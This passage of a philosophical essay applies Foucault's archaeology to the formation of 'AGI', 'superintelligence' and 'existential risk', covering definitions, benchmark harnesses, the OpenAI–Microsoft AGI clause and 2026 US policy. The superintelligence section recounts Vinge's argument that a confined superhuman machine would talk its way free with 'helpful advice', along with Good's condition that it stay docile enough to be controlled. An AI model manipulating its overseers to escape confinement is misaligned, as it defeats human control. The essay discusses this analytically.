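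This need not be a serious problem for Foucault. He attacked the idea that consciousness is the sovereign source of history, and an economist who notices a contradiction she did not create is hardly sovereign. She works with the concepts available to her, and a few others may notice the same difficulty at about the same time. But if Foucault accepts this answer, then people and their reasons partly explain change, and he deliberately left them out of his description.

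### The missing clutch

Lecourt gave the Marxist version of the difficulty, complaining that Foucault could not connect discourse with the rest of society. He traced the failure to the distinction between discursive and non-discursive practices, which Foucault constantly needs but never explains. Foucault sets the two kinds of practice side by side, without a principle for deciding which determines the other. Lecourt took up the word *embrayage*, French for the clutch that couples an engine to the gears, to name the missing connection.

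Lecourt's best example is the doctor. Foucault used the words "we also know" to introduce the change in the doctor's status and its connection with the economy of industrial societies. Lecourt called this hearsay knowledge, since Foucault gives no way to understand how the economic change altered the doctor's position. Lecourt also objected that Foucault's lists of institutions, economic processes, patterns of behaviour and techniques were amalgams without a principle.

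Foucault counted discursive relations as a third kind, distinct from both the primary relations between institutions and secondary relations. Lecourt simplified this by writing that Foucault calls discursive relations secondary to the primary ones, which makes Foucault seem to have half accepted that society comes first and discourse depends on it.

Foucault wrote that a system of formation determines what must happen for a change in institutions, social relations or the economy to appear within a discourse as a new object or concept. Throughout the nineteenth century, criminal law, population pressure, the demand for labour, public assistance and the legal conditions of confinement kept changing, but psychiatrists went on relating them to one another in the same way. On this account, one event can have quite different effects in different discourses. If factories closed and more men took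 to the roads, an economist might write about the price of labour, while a psychiatrist might describe a pathological urge to wander.

This partly answers Lecourt. It addresses how social change enters a discourse whose relations stay the same, but leaves open whether social change can also alter those relations. Foucault held that the uses governments and classes make of a discourse are among its formative elements, which suggests that social change can alter them, but he gave no example that traces such an influence from beginning to end.

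The dispute about ideology is similar. According to Kingston University's summary, Foucault's work and Althusser's had come to look like parts of one project, so an Althusserian had reason to hope for a theory of ideology from Foucault. Althusser had held that a science breaks away from ideology. Foucault replied that a science can correct its errors and become more rigorous without ending its relations with ideology. Asking about ideology therefore means asking how a science functions as one practice among others. For example, someone could object to what economists do for employers without claiming that the economists' theorems are false.

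Lecourt praised Foucault for seeing that ideology is more than error. But he thought Foucault lacked a class point of view, and used Marx and Ricardo to show this. Foucault held that surplus value and the falling rate of profit can be described within the system already at work in Ricardo's economics, and that in Marx they also belong to a new discursive practice. Lecourt argued that the new practice arose because Marx had taken the side of the proletariat. He quoted Marx's remark that Ricardo naively took the conflict between wages and profits for a social law of nature.

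But taking sides can't be the whole explanation. The English writer Thomas Hodgskin defended workers' claims against capital in 1825, with arguments close to Ricardo's economics, but did not produce Marx's theory. Lecourt also conceded that the Marxist scheme, in which the economic base determines ideology in the last instance, was "still descriptive" and did not give the mechanism linking the two. Dreyfus and Rabinow could make the same complaint about Lecourt's Marxism that they made about archaeology.

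### How to show that a rule is false

Most of these arguments are about rules in general, and a historian can make more progress by testing a particular rule. A good candidate is Foucault's claim that eighteenth-century naturalists could not decipher plants or animals as signs, or work by learned commentary on a sacred text.

To test this claim, the historian must first decide who counts as a naturalist without using the rule. Otherwise she could dismiss any author who breaks the rule as not a naturalist. She might take the people who corresponded with Linnaeus or Buffon, published descriptions of specimens and had their names attached to species by others in the field. Then she would look for one of them making an argument the rule excludes. He might argue, as some Renaissance doctors had, that a walnut is good for the brain because its kernel looks like one, and classify the walnut on that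 basis.

Finding such a passage would not disprove the rule, because people can break rules that exist. Recording an old belief under Linnaeus's last heading does not break it. The historian has to see how the writer's colleagues reacted. If they ignored the argument or mocked it as superstition, that would support the rule. The rule would be false if they repeatedly treated such arguments as ordinary contributions, answering one reading of the signs with a better one or changing a classification because of it.

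Johann Jakob Scheuchzer, a doctor and naturalist in Zurich, is a promising counterexample. His *Physica sacra* (1731–35) explains the animals, plants and natural events in the Bible, which looks like learned commentary on a sacred text. A defender could reply that Scheuchzer was using natural history to explain Scripture, and that Foucault himself listed biblical commentary among the neighbouring subjects on which naturalists drew. The rule then has to be narrower than it first appeared, and can forbid naturalists only from settling what a specimen is by interpreting Scripture.

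Scheuchzer's fossil is a test of even this narrower rule. In 1726 he announced that a skeleton found near Lake Constance was that of a man drowned in Noah's Flood. Later naturalists took it for a catfish or a lizard, and in 1811 Cuvier chipped away more of the stone, exposed the forelimbs and showed that it was a giant salamander. The biblical story had shaped what Scheuchzer expected to find, but Cuvier refuted him by comparing bones. Foucault's rule would have failed if naturalists had gone on weighing Genesis against the anatomy and had accepted a verse as decisive. One skeleton can't settle the matter, and a careful study would need many such disputes, preferably from well before Cuvier, whom Foucault placed at the start of a different period.

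If the historian found no naturalist reading signs in plants, the field's rules of formation might be the reason. But Foucault allowed that neighbouring discourses can also exclude statements that a field's own rules would permit, so the absence alone would not tell her which was responsible. She would learn more by finding cases where someone tried the forbidden argument and reading how others replied.

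## How was "AGI" formed as an object?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a name for AI of broadly human-level ability. People who use the term disagree about what it means and whether such AI already exists, so it is a good test of Foucault's rules on a discourse that is still developing. Scholars have studied how people talk about AI, but there seems to be no published archaeology of AGI in Foucault's strict sense. Anyone who applies his headings to AGI therefore has to choose the documents and draw the connections themselves, and readers may dispute those choices.

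### A name coined twice

Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) for a conference on nanotechnology. Most of the paper concerns self-copying machines that could build weapons atom by atom, and the arms race that rival states might start with them. He thought advanced AI could bring the same danger by itself, because human beings had always limited how fast a country could arm. They get tired, make mistakes and resist fighting senseless wars. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military task, from running a mine to planning a battle. These systems did not have to be conscious or work like a brain.

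Five years later Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel asked colleagues to suggest a title, and Shane Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The book appeared in 2007, and the term spread through a series of conferences. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes Goertzel's account, in which he learned only some years later that Gubrud had used the phrase first.

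Canguilhem's warning about the word "reflex" applies to treating Gubrud as the forerunner, as a conventional history would, because he used the phrase in a different debate. He was answering theorists of nuclear deterrence, who asked whether a confrontation between armed states was stable. Goertzel and Legg were answering other AI researchers, whose programs did one thing well and nothing else. Yet Gubrud's definition, which is based on replacing people at work, is closer to the one OpenAI later adopted than to Goertzel's, which stresses adapting to new goals and carrying knowledge from one context to another.

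Two groups arrived at the phrase independently, perhaps because its parts were already familiar. Psychologists had long spoken of "general intelligence" and computer scientists of "artificial intelligence", so joining the two took little invention. This explanation is at least as likely as a common set of conditions behind both groups' choice of phrase.

### Where AGI stood out

For Foucault, an object first stands out in settings with their own norms and tolerance for deviation. The earliest such setting for AGI was AI research. Researchers had aimed at human-level intelligence since the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, but by the early 2000s the field had many successes that fell short of it. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess. Goertzel and others called such systems "narrow AI", so they also needed a name for the human-level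 intelligence the field had not achieved.

Investment was another setting. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and the company later described its long-term aim as solving intelligence by developing AGI. OpenAI, founded in 2015, published a charter in 2018 that defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Investors in such a company are funding something that does not exist yet and want to know what it would be, and the charter defines it in economic terms they can use.

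Contracts and benchmarks distinguished AGI more precisely. The parties to a contract need to know the day a condition is met. Benchmark designers look for tasks that people find easy and machines fail. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of such tests called ARC-AGI, says their purpose is to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI.

These settings have different thresholds, as Foucault thought families and courtrooms did. If a system forgets each conversation when it ends, an engineer with a product to ship can feed the old material back in and hardly notice the fault. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats the same fault as a form of amnesia and perhaps the greatest obstacle to AGI. Under a profit target, it would not count as a fault at all.

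### Who could say what counted

No profession has the authority over AGI that doctors acquired over madness. OpenAI claimed some of that authority in its charter, and for several years a contract gave OpenAI's judgement legal and financial consequences.

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI said that its own board would determine when it had attained AGI, and that such a system would fall outside Microsoft's licence and the other commercial terms. OpenAI could therefore end many of Microsoft's rights by declaring that the object "AGI" now existed. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a press report that the two companies considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants can check whether a system has made that much profit, but nobody can check in the same way whether it outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work".

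In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI, but its rights to confidential research methods would end with the panel's verdict or in 2030, whichever came first. The panel was close to what Foucault called an authority of delimitation, because it had recognised standing to decide what counted as AGI, and payments between the companies depended on its decision.

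It lasted on paper for six months. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI did not mention AGI in the announcement, and The Decoder reported that the AGI clause was gone. The companies had replaced AGI with dates, which need no expert to interpret, without agreeing on what AGI is.

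ARC Prize has another kind of authority, because the leading laboratories submit their models to its tests and publicise the results. Forecasting platforms have a more modest kind. A platform that asks when AGI will arrive has to specify what would settle the question, and whoever writes those conditions defines the object for everyone who bets or forecasts on it.

By Webb's criterion, even a paper without official status may count as an authority if other people build on it. *A Definition of AGI* has 33 authors, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry. Other researchers soon took up its categories. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), for example, maps the ten domains in *A Definition of AGI* onto theories of human ability.

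### Ladders and profiles

The simplest grid for AGI is a ladder with narrow AI at the bottom, general AI in the middle and superintelligence at the top. It ranks very different systems on a single scale and suggests that they will arrive in that order.

In 2023 a group at Google DeepMind that included Legg replaced the ladder with a table. One axis separates narrow from general systems, and the other grades their performance against people's. An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, and a "competent" one at least matches the median skilled adult. The next two grades start at the 90th and 99th percentiles, and systems in the top grade outperform everyone. The group classed ChatGPT as emerging AGI and put no system in the competent general cell. Because the table makes AGI a matter of degree, someone in 2023 could say without contradiction that AGI existed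 and that it was far off.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their grid from tests of human abilities. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by analysing which abilities tend to go together in people's test results. From it they derived ten domains, each worth ten points, and left out physical abilities such as touch and motor skill. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

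| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The total depends heavily on how one combines the rows. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90 per cent on speed and zero on memory storage. The speed earns it nine points towards AGI, though one may doubt that anything unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the same objection more generally, that an arithmetic mean lets an excellent result in one domain hide a complete absence in another. If one multiplied the ten domain scores in the table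 and took the tenth root (the geometric mean), GPT-5 would score zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They call their weights one of many possible configurations, warn that a system could score 90 and still be crippled by its lack of memory, and recommend publishing the whole profile. Their grid usefully lets a critic say exactly which row is wrong. It works much less well as a measure of a single quantity called AGI, because the theory of human abilities doesn't determine the weights for a machine.

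Foucault's claim about the doctor who thinks in faculties and the doctor who thinks in organs holds up well here. On the DeepMind grid, a system improves by rising through percentiles, while on the Hendrycks grid it improves by filling in missing parts. Only the Hendrycks grid lets someone describe a machine with no long-term memory storage as a mind with a particular deficit.

### One system under several specifications

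OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. By then, declaring AGI no longer ended any payments to Microsoft.

OpenAI also said that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's third benchmark, which consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, build a model of how the game behaves, and plan. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who between them solved them all, and recorded the median number of moves successful players needed at each level.

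On these games Astra scored either 62.7 per cent or 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long conversations so that earlier work remains usable.

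Astra's score is 62.7 per cent if "Astra" means the model alone, which has to manage with its own notes, and 99.9 per cent if it means the model together with the memory system its makers built around it. With the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on how much reasoning testers allowed, while every score with the Adapter was above 96 per cent. This suggests that much of the shortfall came from losing track of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably be wary of the higher figure, because they describe the use of long contexts in place of real memory as a "contortion" that gives an illusion of generality. An engineer could reply that people also rely on external records, such as diaries.

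OpenAI had argued for its own settings before Astra appeared. In July, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize has since begun to publish both kinds of result, though it still uses the Standard harness to compare companies. Journalists sometimes mixed the two. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own coverage used the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the scores are 62.7 and 7.8, still a very large gain.

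ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human being can, and to do so as efficiently. It chose to measure efficiency in moves, and with the Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the games' levels. Astra was far less efficient than people in terms of money, since each of its runs cost at least $17,000, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted.

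ARC Prize did not say that Astra was AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it repeated that the games are closed worlds with fixed rules, unlike the situations people face outside them. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which Astra had not done. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". On this view, ARC-AGI-3 results can count against a claim to AGI but cannot establish one. Each benchmark in the series replaces an easier one, so ARC Prize redefines the gap it is trying to measure whenever a system closes it. A critic could call this moving the goalposts. ARC Prize answers that a test can only reveal differences its designers have thought of, which is fair as long as nobody treats a particular score as proof of AGI.

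On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution on the same day. Marcus replied within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Fortune's September coverage (2026) adds that he asked whether Huang had a financial incentive.

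In a passage of his post that a forum user, gleem, copied into *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus accepts reports that Astra is "a genuine advance" and feels vindicated that it uses symbolic models of the games, an approach he had long recommended. So he and Huang differed less about what Astra could do than about the word "AGI". Forrester turned the complaint back on Marcus, who had helped to write *A Definition of AGI* but then relied on a list of ten requirements from a bet, some of which resemble superintelligence. The charge has some force, but it does not help Huang's case, because Huang had given no definition.

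### How the definition moves the date

Huang had announced AGI once already. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI could start a technology company and make it worth a billion dollars. Huang thought it already could, and said "I think we've achieved AGI". He added that Fridman had not required the company to keep its value. Fortune (2026) commented that few AI researchers would accept this test. The test is narrower than most, since building such a company may not require the full range of human abilities.

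A stricter standard puts the arrival of AGI later. Hendrycks and colleagues, who require a full score in all ten domains, wrote in October 2025 that a system was unlikely to achieve this within the next year. Huang made his announcement within that year, but the two statements don't conflict, because an AI might build a billion-dollar company without being able to store new memories. An even stricter standard could count a system as AGI only if it outperformed a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

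Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has two questions about AGI. To count as "weakly general AI" in the first, a single system must pass a text-based Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell the machine from a person, and do well on some language puzzles, school mathematics and an old video game. The second question is harder. A system must pass a longer and more hostile Turing test, give expert-level answers in many subjects, write programs, and use a robot to assemble a model car by following the instructions. Forecasters generally expect a system to meet the first set of conditions before the second.

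Forecast dates can depend on who is forecasting as well as on how the question is worded, since people who volunteer forecasts about AI may expect faster progress than others do. But both Metaculus questions are open to the same public, so the difference between their expected dates is probably due mainly to the conditions in each question.

Foucault warned against assuming that statements are about the same object just because they share a word. For example, one person may say that AGI is two years away and another that it is twenty. Both forecasts could come true if the first person means a system that can pass a text-based Turing test and play a video game, and the second means one that performs at the 90th percentile in every desk job.

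### One set of rules or several objects?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compared definitions of AGI and human-level AI and found many differences. Some authors make economic value the test and others reject it. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed testing whether a machine could walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee, whereas the DeepMind group left out physical tasks without explaining why. Authors also disagree about whether a machine has to work in a human-like way or only get the same results, whether ability has to be general, and whether a group can be intelligent or only a single system. Most definitions treat intelligence only as a means to given goals, so a machine's ability to question its goals doesn't count as intelligence.

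They trace these choices to values. Intelligence is what philosophers call a *thick* concept, one that both describes and evaluates behaviour, so deciding which tasks count is partly deciding which tasks are worth doing. In a later paper with a larger group, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the familiar term gives an "illusion of consensus", which keeps researchers from arguing openly about what they are trying to build. They recommend several specific goals in place of one, and more say for people outside the field. They are also doubtful about ARC's tests, which they fear encourage a race for top scores, magnified by the news, as happened with the 99.9 per cent figure.

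Foucault would not have expected consensus, just as he did not expect it between Physiocrats and utilitarians. But the alternatives at a point of diffraction contradict each other. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe many of the choices they found as "differences in focus and emphasis", which need not conflict. If "AGI" means one thing in ARC Prize's reports and another in Brockman's briefing, both can be right about Astra, and there is no point of diffraction between them.

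The specifications look like this when set side by side.

| Specification | What a system has to do | How anyone would tell |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military task | No test given |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | The board's judgement, and from October 2025 a panel's |
| Google DeepMind, 2023 | Match people across a wide range of non-physical tasks, by degrees | Percentiles, on tests still to be chosen |
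| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Match a well-educated adult in ten domains | A score of 100 |
| ARC Prize, 2026 | Learn any human skill as efficiently as a person | No sufficient test |

One way to decide is to look at how people in the field treat each other's verdicts. Marcus treated Huang's announcement as a badly supported claim about a scientific question they shared, not as a use of the word in another sense. Accusing someone of moving the goalposts also makes sense only if there is one goal. Hendrycks and colleagues argue against the profit definition by noting that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. They would not need to refute that definition if it merely used "AGI" to mean something else.

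These people also seem to make a few of the same connections. They connect tests of human ability with tests of machines, so that a model's answers count as evidence about something like a mind. They treat scores as points on a path, so that a better result on a game either counts as a step towards AGI or doesn't. And they connect the laboratory that builds a system with outsiders who may confirm or reject its description, much as psychiatry connected the doctor with the court. Without these links, a score on a set of puzzles would not lead anyone to ask whether a new era has begun.

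The links may also change the systems. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote a finding from the sociology of measurement that a common standard becomes "more constitutive of what it measures" as institutions build it into their work. This is closer to Tsou's example of dog breeders, because developers who want their model to count as AGI can train and equip it to do well on whatever criteria are used. It is not Hacking's looping, since models are not aware of being classified.

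Gubrud's paper falls outside this discourse, since none of the three links appears in it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues published by RAND, an American policy research organisation, has a title that suggests a similar subject, but the term reached security policy after AI companies had made AGI their goal. The Microsoft contract is a doubtful case. It used the word but reportedly defined it in a way that most researchers would reject. When the parties dropped the clause, the argument over AGI went on as before. Under Foucault's criteria, one could say either that a separate object with the same name had disappeared, or that one of many objects had disappeared from a formation whose rules survived. The first description is simpler, because the contract's object depended on what the two companies agreed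 to pay and on nothing that others in the argument used as evidence.

For the rest, the case for a single formation is fairly good, but it has the same weakness as Foucault's case about money as a pledge: anyone can find common rules by describing them broadly enough. A proposed rule should therefore be tested against possible counterexamples. One candidate rule is that every specification takes human beings as the yardstick. Legg seems to violate it, because he and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, with no mention of people. Nobody dismissed this as irrelevant, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite the pair's work as part of their own subject. The rule therefore fails for definitions of machine intelligence. It may still hold for the line at which a system becomes AGI, which all five entries in the table draw by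 comparison with human beings. The profit figure was the one proposal that drew the line without that comparison, and Hendrycks and colleagues specifically ruled it out.

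## How were "superintelligence" and "existential risk" formed as objects?

People usually define AGI by comparing a machine with a human being. *Superintelligence* means a mind or machine far beyond human ability in most or all fields, so the same comparison can show that a system has passed the human level but not by how much. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nobody has observed a superintelligence or an existential catastrophe, but researchers have estimated the probability of such a catastrophe, and in 2026 the United States government adopted "Super Intelligence" as an official term. As with AGI, there seems to be no published archaeology of either object.

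### From Good's machine to Bostrom's definition

The British mathematician Irving John Good introduced the *ultraintelligent machine* in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined it as a machine that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

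The argument does not establish how far the explosion would go. Suppose the first machine is 50% more able than its designers, the second is 25% more able than the first, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine improves on the last, but none is ever two and a half times as able as the original designers. A runaway requires that the gains do not shrink too quickly, which depends on engineering facts that Good's definition leaves out.

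Good's paper opens by presenting the machine as something people need in order to survive: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Much of the paper is about how brains and machines might represent and recall meaning, and danger is not its main subject. According to an acknowledgement that the blog flyingpenguin reproduces in *Good 1964*, Good based the paper on a talk at a neuropsychiatric institute in Los Angeles in 1962 and another to electrical engineers in 1963.

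Good attached the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the sentence before that condition. By Foucault's criteria the shorter version is a different statement, although every word in it is Good's, because it keeps the promise and omits the problem of control.

In January 1983 the American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote in the magazine *Omni* that human history would reach "a kind of singularity" once people created intelligences greater than their own. He presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, large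 networks, close links between people and machines, or improvements to the human brain.

Vinge thought Good had avoided the most disturbing consequences, because such a machine would be no more our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. He considered and rejected two ways of keeping it safe. Locking it up would fail because it would be like a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his guards, and over years of his own time he would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Building strict rules into it would make it less able than a machine without them, and competitors would prefer the more dangerous model. Vinge named the physical extinction of humanity as one possible result, though perhaps not the scariest.

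He also divided superhuman minds into two kinds. *Weak superhumanity* is a human-like mind that runs very fast. *Strong superhumanity* differs in quality, and Vinge illustrated it by asking whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. He admitted it was hard to say what the strong kind would be like.

Vinge's remarks about his fellow writers fit Foucault's idea of a surface of emergence well. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology may do. They could once set their boldest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now they kept running into an "opaque wall across the future", because even their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Superhuman intelligence stood out because it broke their field's norm that a careful writer can extrapolate. Engineers didn't have this problem,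 since they could work on a machine without describing the world that would follow it.

*Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) collects posts from an online debate that opened with the same problem. Hal Finney observed that if a posthuman is to a human as a human is to an insect, trying to understand a posthuman looks hopeless. Vinge took part, as did Robin Hanson, later known as an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute two years later.

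The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the subject easier to discuss by defining it through a list of abilities. His *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect far superior to "the best human brains in practically every field", and counts social skills and general wisdom among these fields as well as creativity in science. In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), El Louadi and Ben Romdhane credit him with replacing Good's word with "superintelligence", though Vinge had already used the newer term in passing. They reserve "ultraintelligence" for a machine that can also improve its own architecture, and complain that other writers use such terms interchangeably.

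The choice of grid matters here as it did for AGI. A system that designs better computers than any engineer but cannot tell when someone is joking could start Good's intelligence explosion, which requires only skill at designing machines. Bostrom would not call it a superintelligence, because it lacks social skills. Vinge would call a sped-up copy of an ordinary engineer's mind weakly superhuman, but it is unclear whether Bostrom would count it as a superintelligence.

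### From prediction to prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, and people from opposing political camps, such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. The accompanying text described superintelligence as AI that can significantly "outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

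Superintelligence had become something a government could forbid before anyone had made it. The signatories also proposed two authorities of delimitation, scientists and the public, but no procedure for finding out when either had agreed. A regulator would also have to judge in advance which project was going to cross the line, and nobody knows how to measure a planned computer program against "all humans" as an inspector can weigh enriched uranium.

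In a paper of September 2026, Hinton, Bengio and others, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, considered how fast AI is advancing. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper reported tentative extrapolations on which AI could carry out research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. The magazine's headline warned that the pace might become uncontrollable. Good had said only that designing machines is an intellectual activity. People can now ask how long a research project a machine can finish without help, so the first step of his argument now has its own grid. The authorities have also changed, because the evidence for such an extrapolation comes largely from the companies whose staff helped write the paper.

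### Governments take up the word

Until the autumn of 2026, researchers, companies and campaigners had done most of the defining. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios and Reuters reported that Washington said both countries had agreed to the term, while Beijing said it valued Washington's use of it. In a statement the next day, Beijing called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune. This suggests that Beijing was unwilling to let Washington choose the name, but it doesn't prove that the two governments have different objects in mind, since diplomats can discuss the same incidents under two names.

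On 29 September Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires federal agencies, as far as the law permits, to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The administration argued that current systems go well beyond what people had in mind when they coined the older term. Trump said, "The word super is the best word of all and it's the simplest" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

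Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that, for now, "Super Intelligence" in a federal document means exactly what "artificial intelligence" means in an existing statute. That statute covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, which includes a program that suggests films to watch. The signatories of October 2025 meant something else by the word, since they were not asking governments to ban film recommendations. The word therefore names two different objects, and the one in the federal document has existed for decades.

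The order may have more effect through the legal definition of Super Intelligence that the president's science adviser must propose by late November 2026. The adviser must also say whether this definition should modify, expand or replace the current one. Only Congress can enact it. If Congress chose a threshold of ability, some office would have to decide which systems were above it. That office would be an authority of delimitation in the full sense, much like a court that accepts a doctor's diagnosis.

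On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The companies committed to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing, and Trump called the accord "morally binding", although nobody can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the parties chose no common auditor or testing method. The companies can therefore meet their commitments using different evaluators and standards, which leaves them with most of the power to decide what counts as safe.

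In early October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that it will examine biological threats and dangers to banks, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply. It may also consider whether laboratories should be legally required to report hacking and security breaches. Two Democratic members of Congress doubted that a task force could replace enforceable rules. The force can influence which AI dangers the government recognises, and the reported list divides them by economic sector and does not include human extinction.

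For Webb, an institution is an authority when others accept its line and build on it. This has begun inside the government, where the National Institute of Standards and Technology has announced that it is changing the wording of its communications. Outside the government, the results are mixed. On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House regards anyone who still uses the old term as "THE ENEMY". On 27 October he complained that the Wall Street Journal was still using it and promised to ban it in official documents "and everything else", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026), though his order applies only to the executive branch. His complaint suggests that journalists have not accepted the new name. So far the government has authority over the wording of its own documents, but much less over the object that researchers discuss.

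### A grid for the worst things that can happen

Existential risk has a clearer starting point, because one author named it, defined it and listed the risks it covers in a single paper. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by scope, the size of the group at risk, and by intensity, how badly each member of the group would suffer. This gave a grid of six cells, with an example in each. (A 2013 revision renamed intensity "severity" and extended scope to future generations.) A risk is *terminal* if it would kill its victims or irreversibly cripple their chance of the sort of life they aspire to, so a lifetime in prison is terminal for one person.

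| | Personal | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
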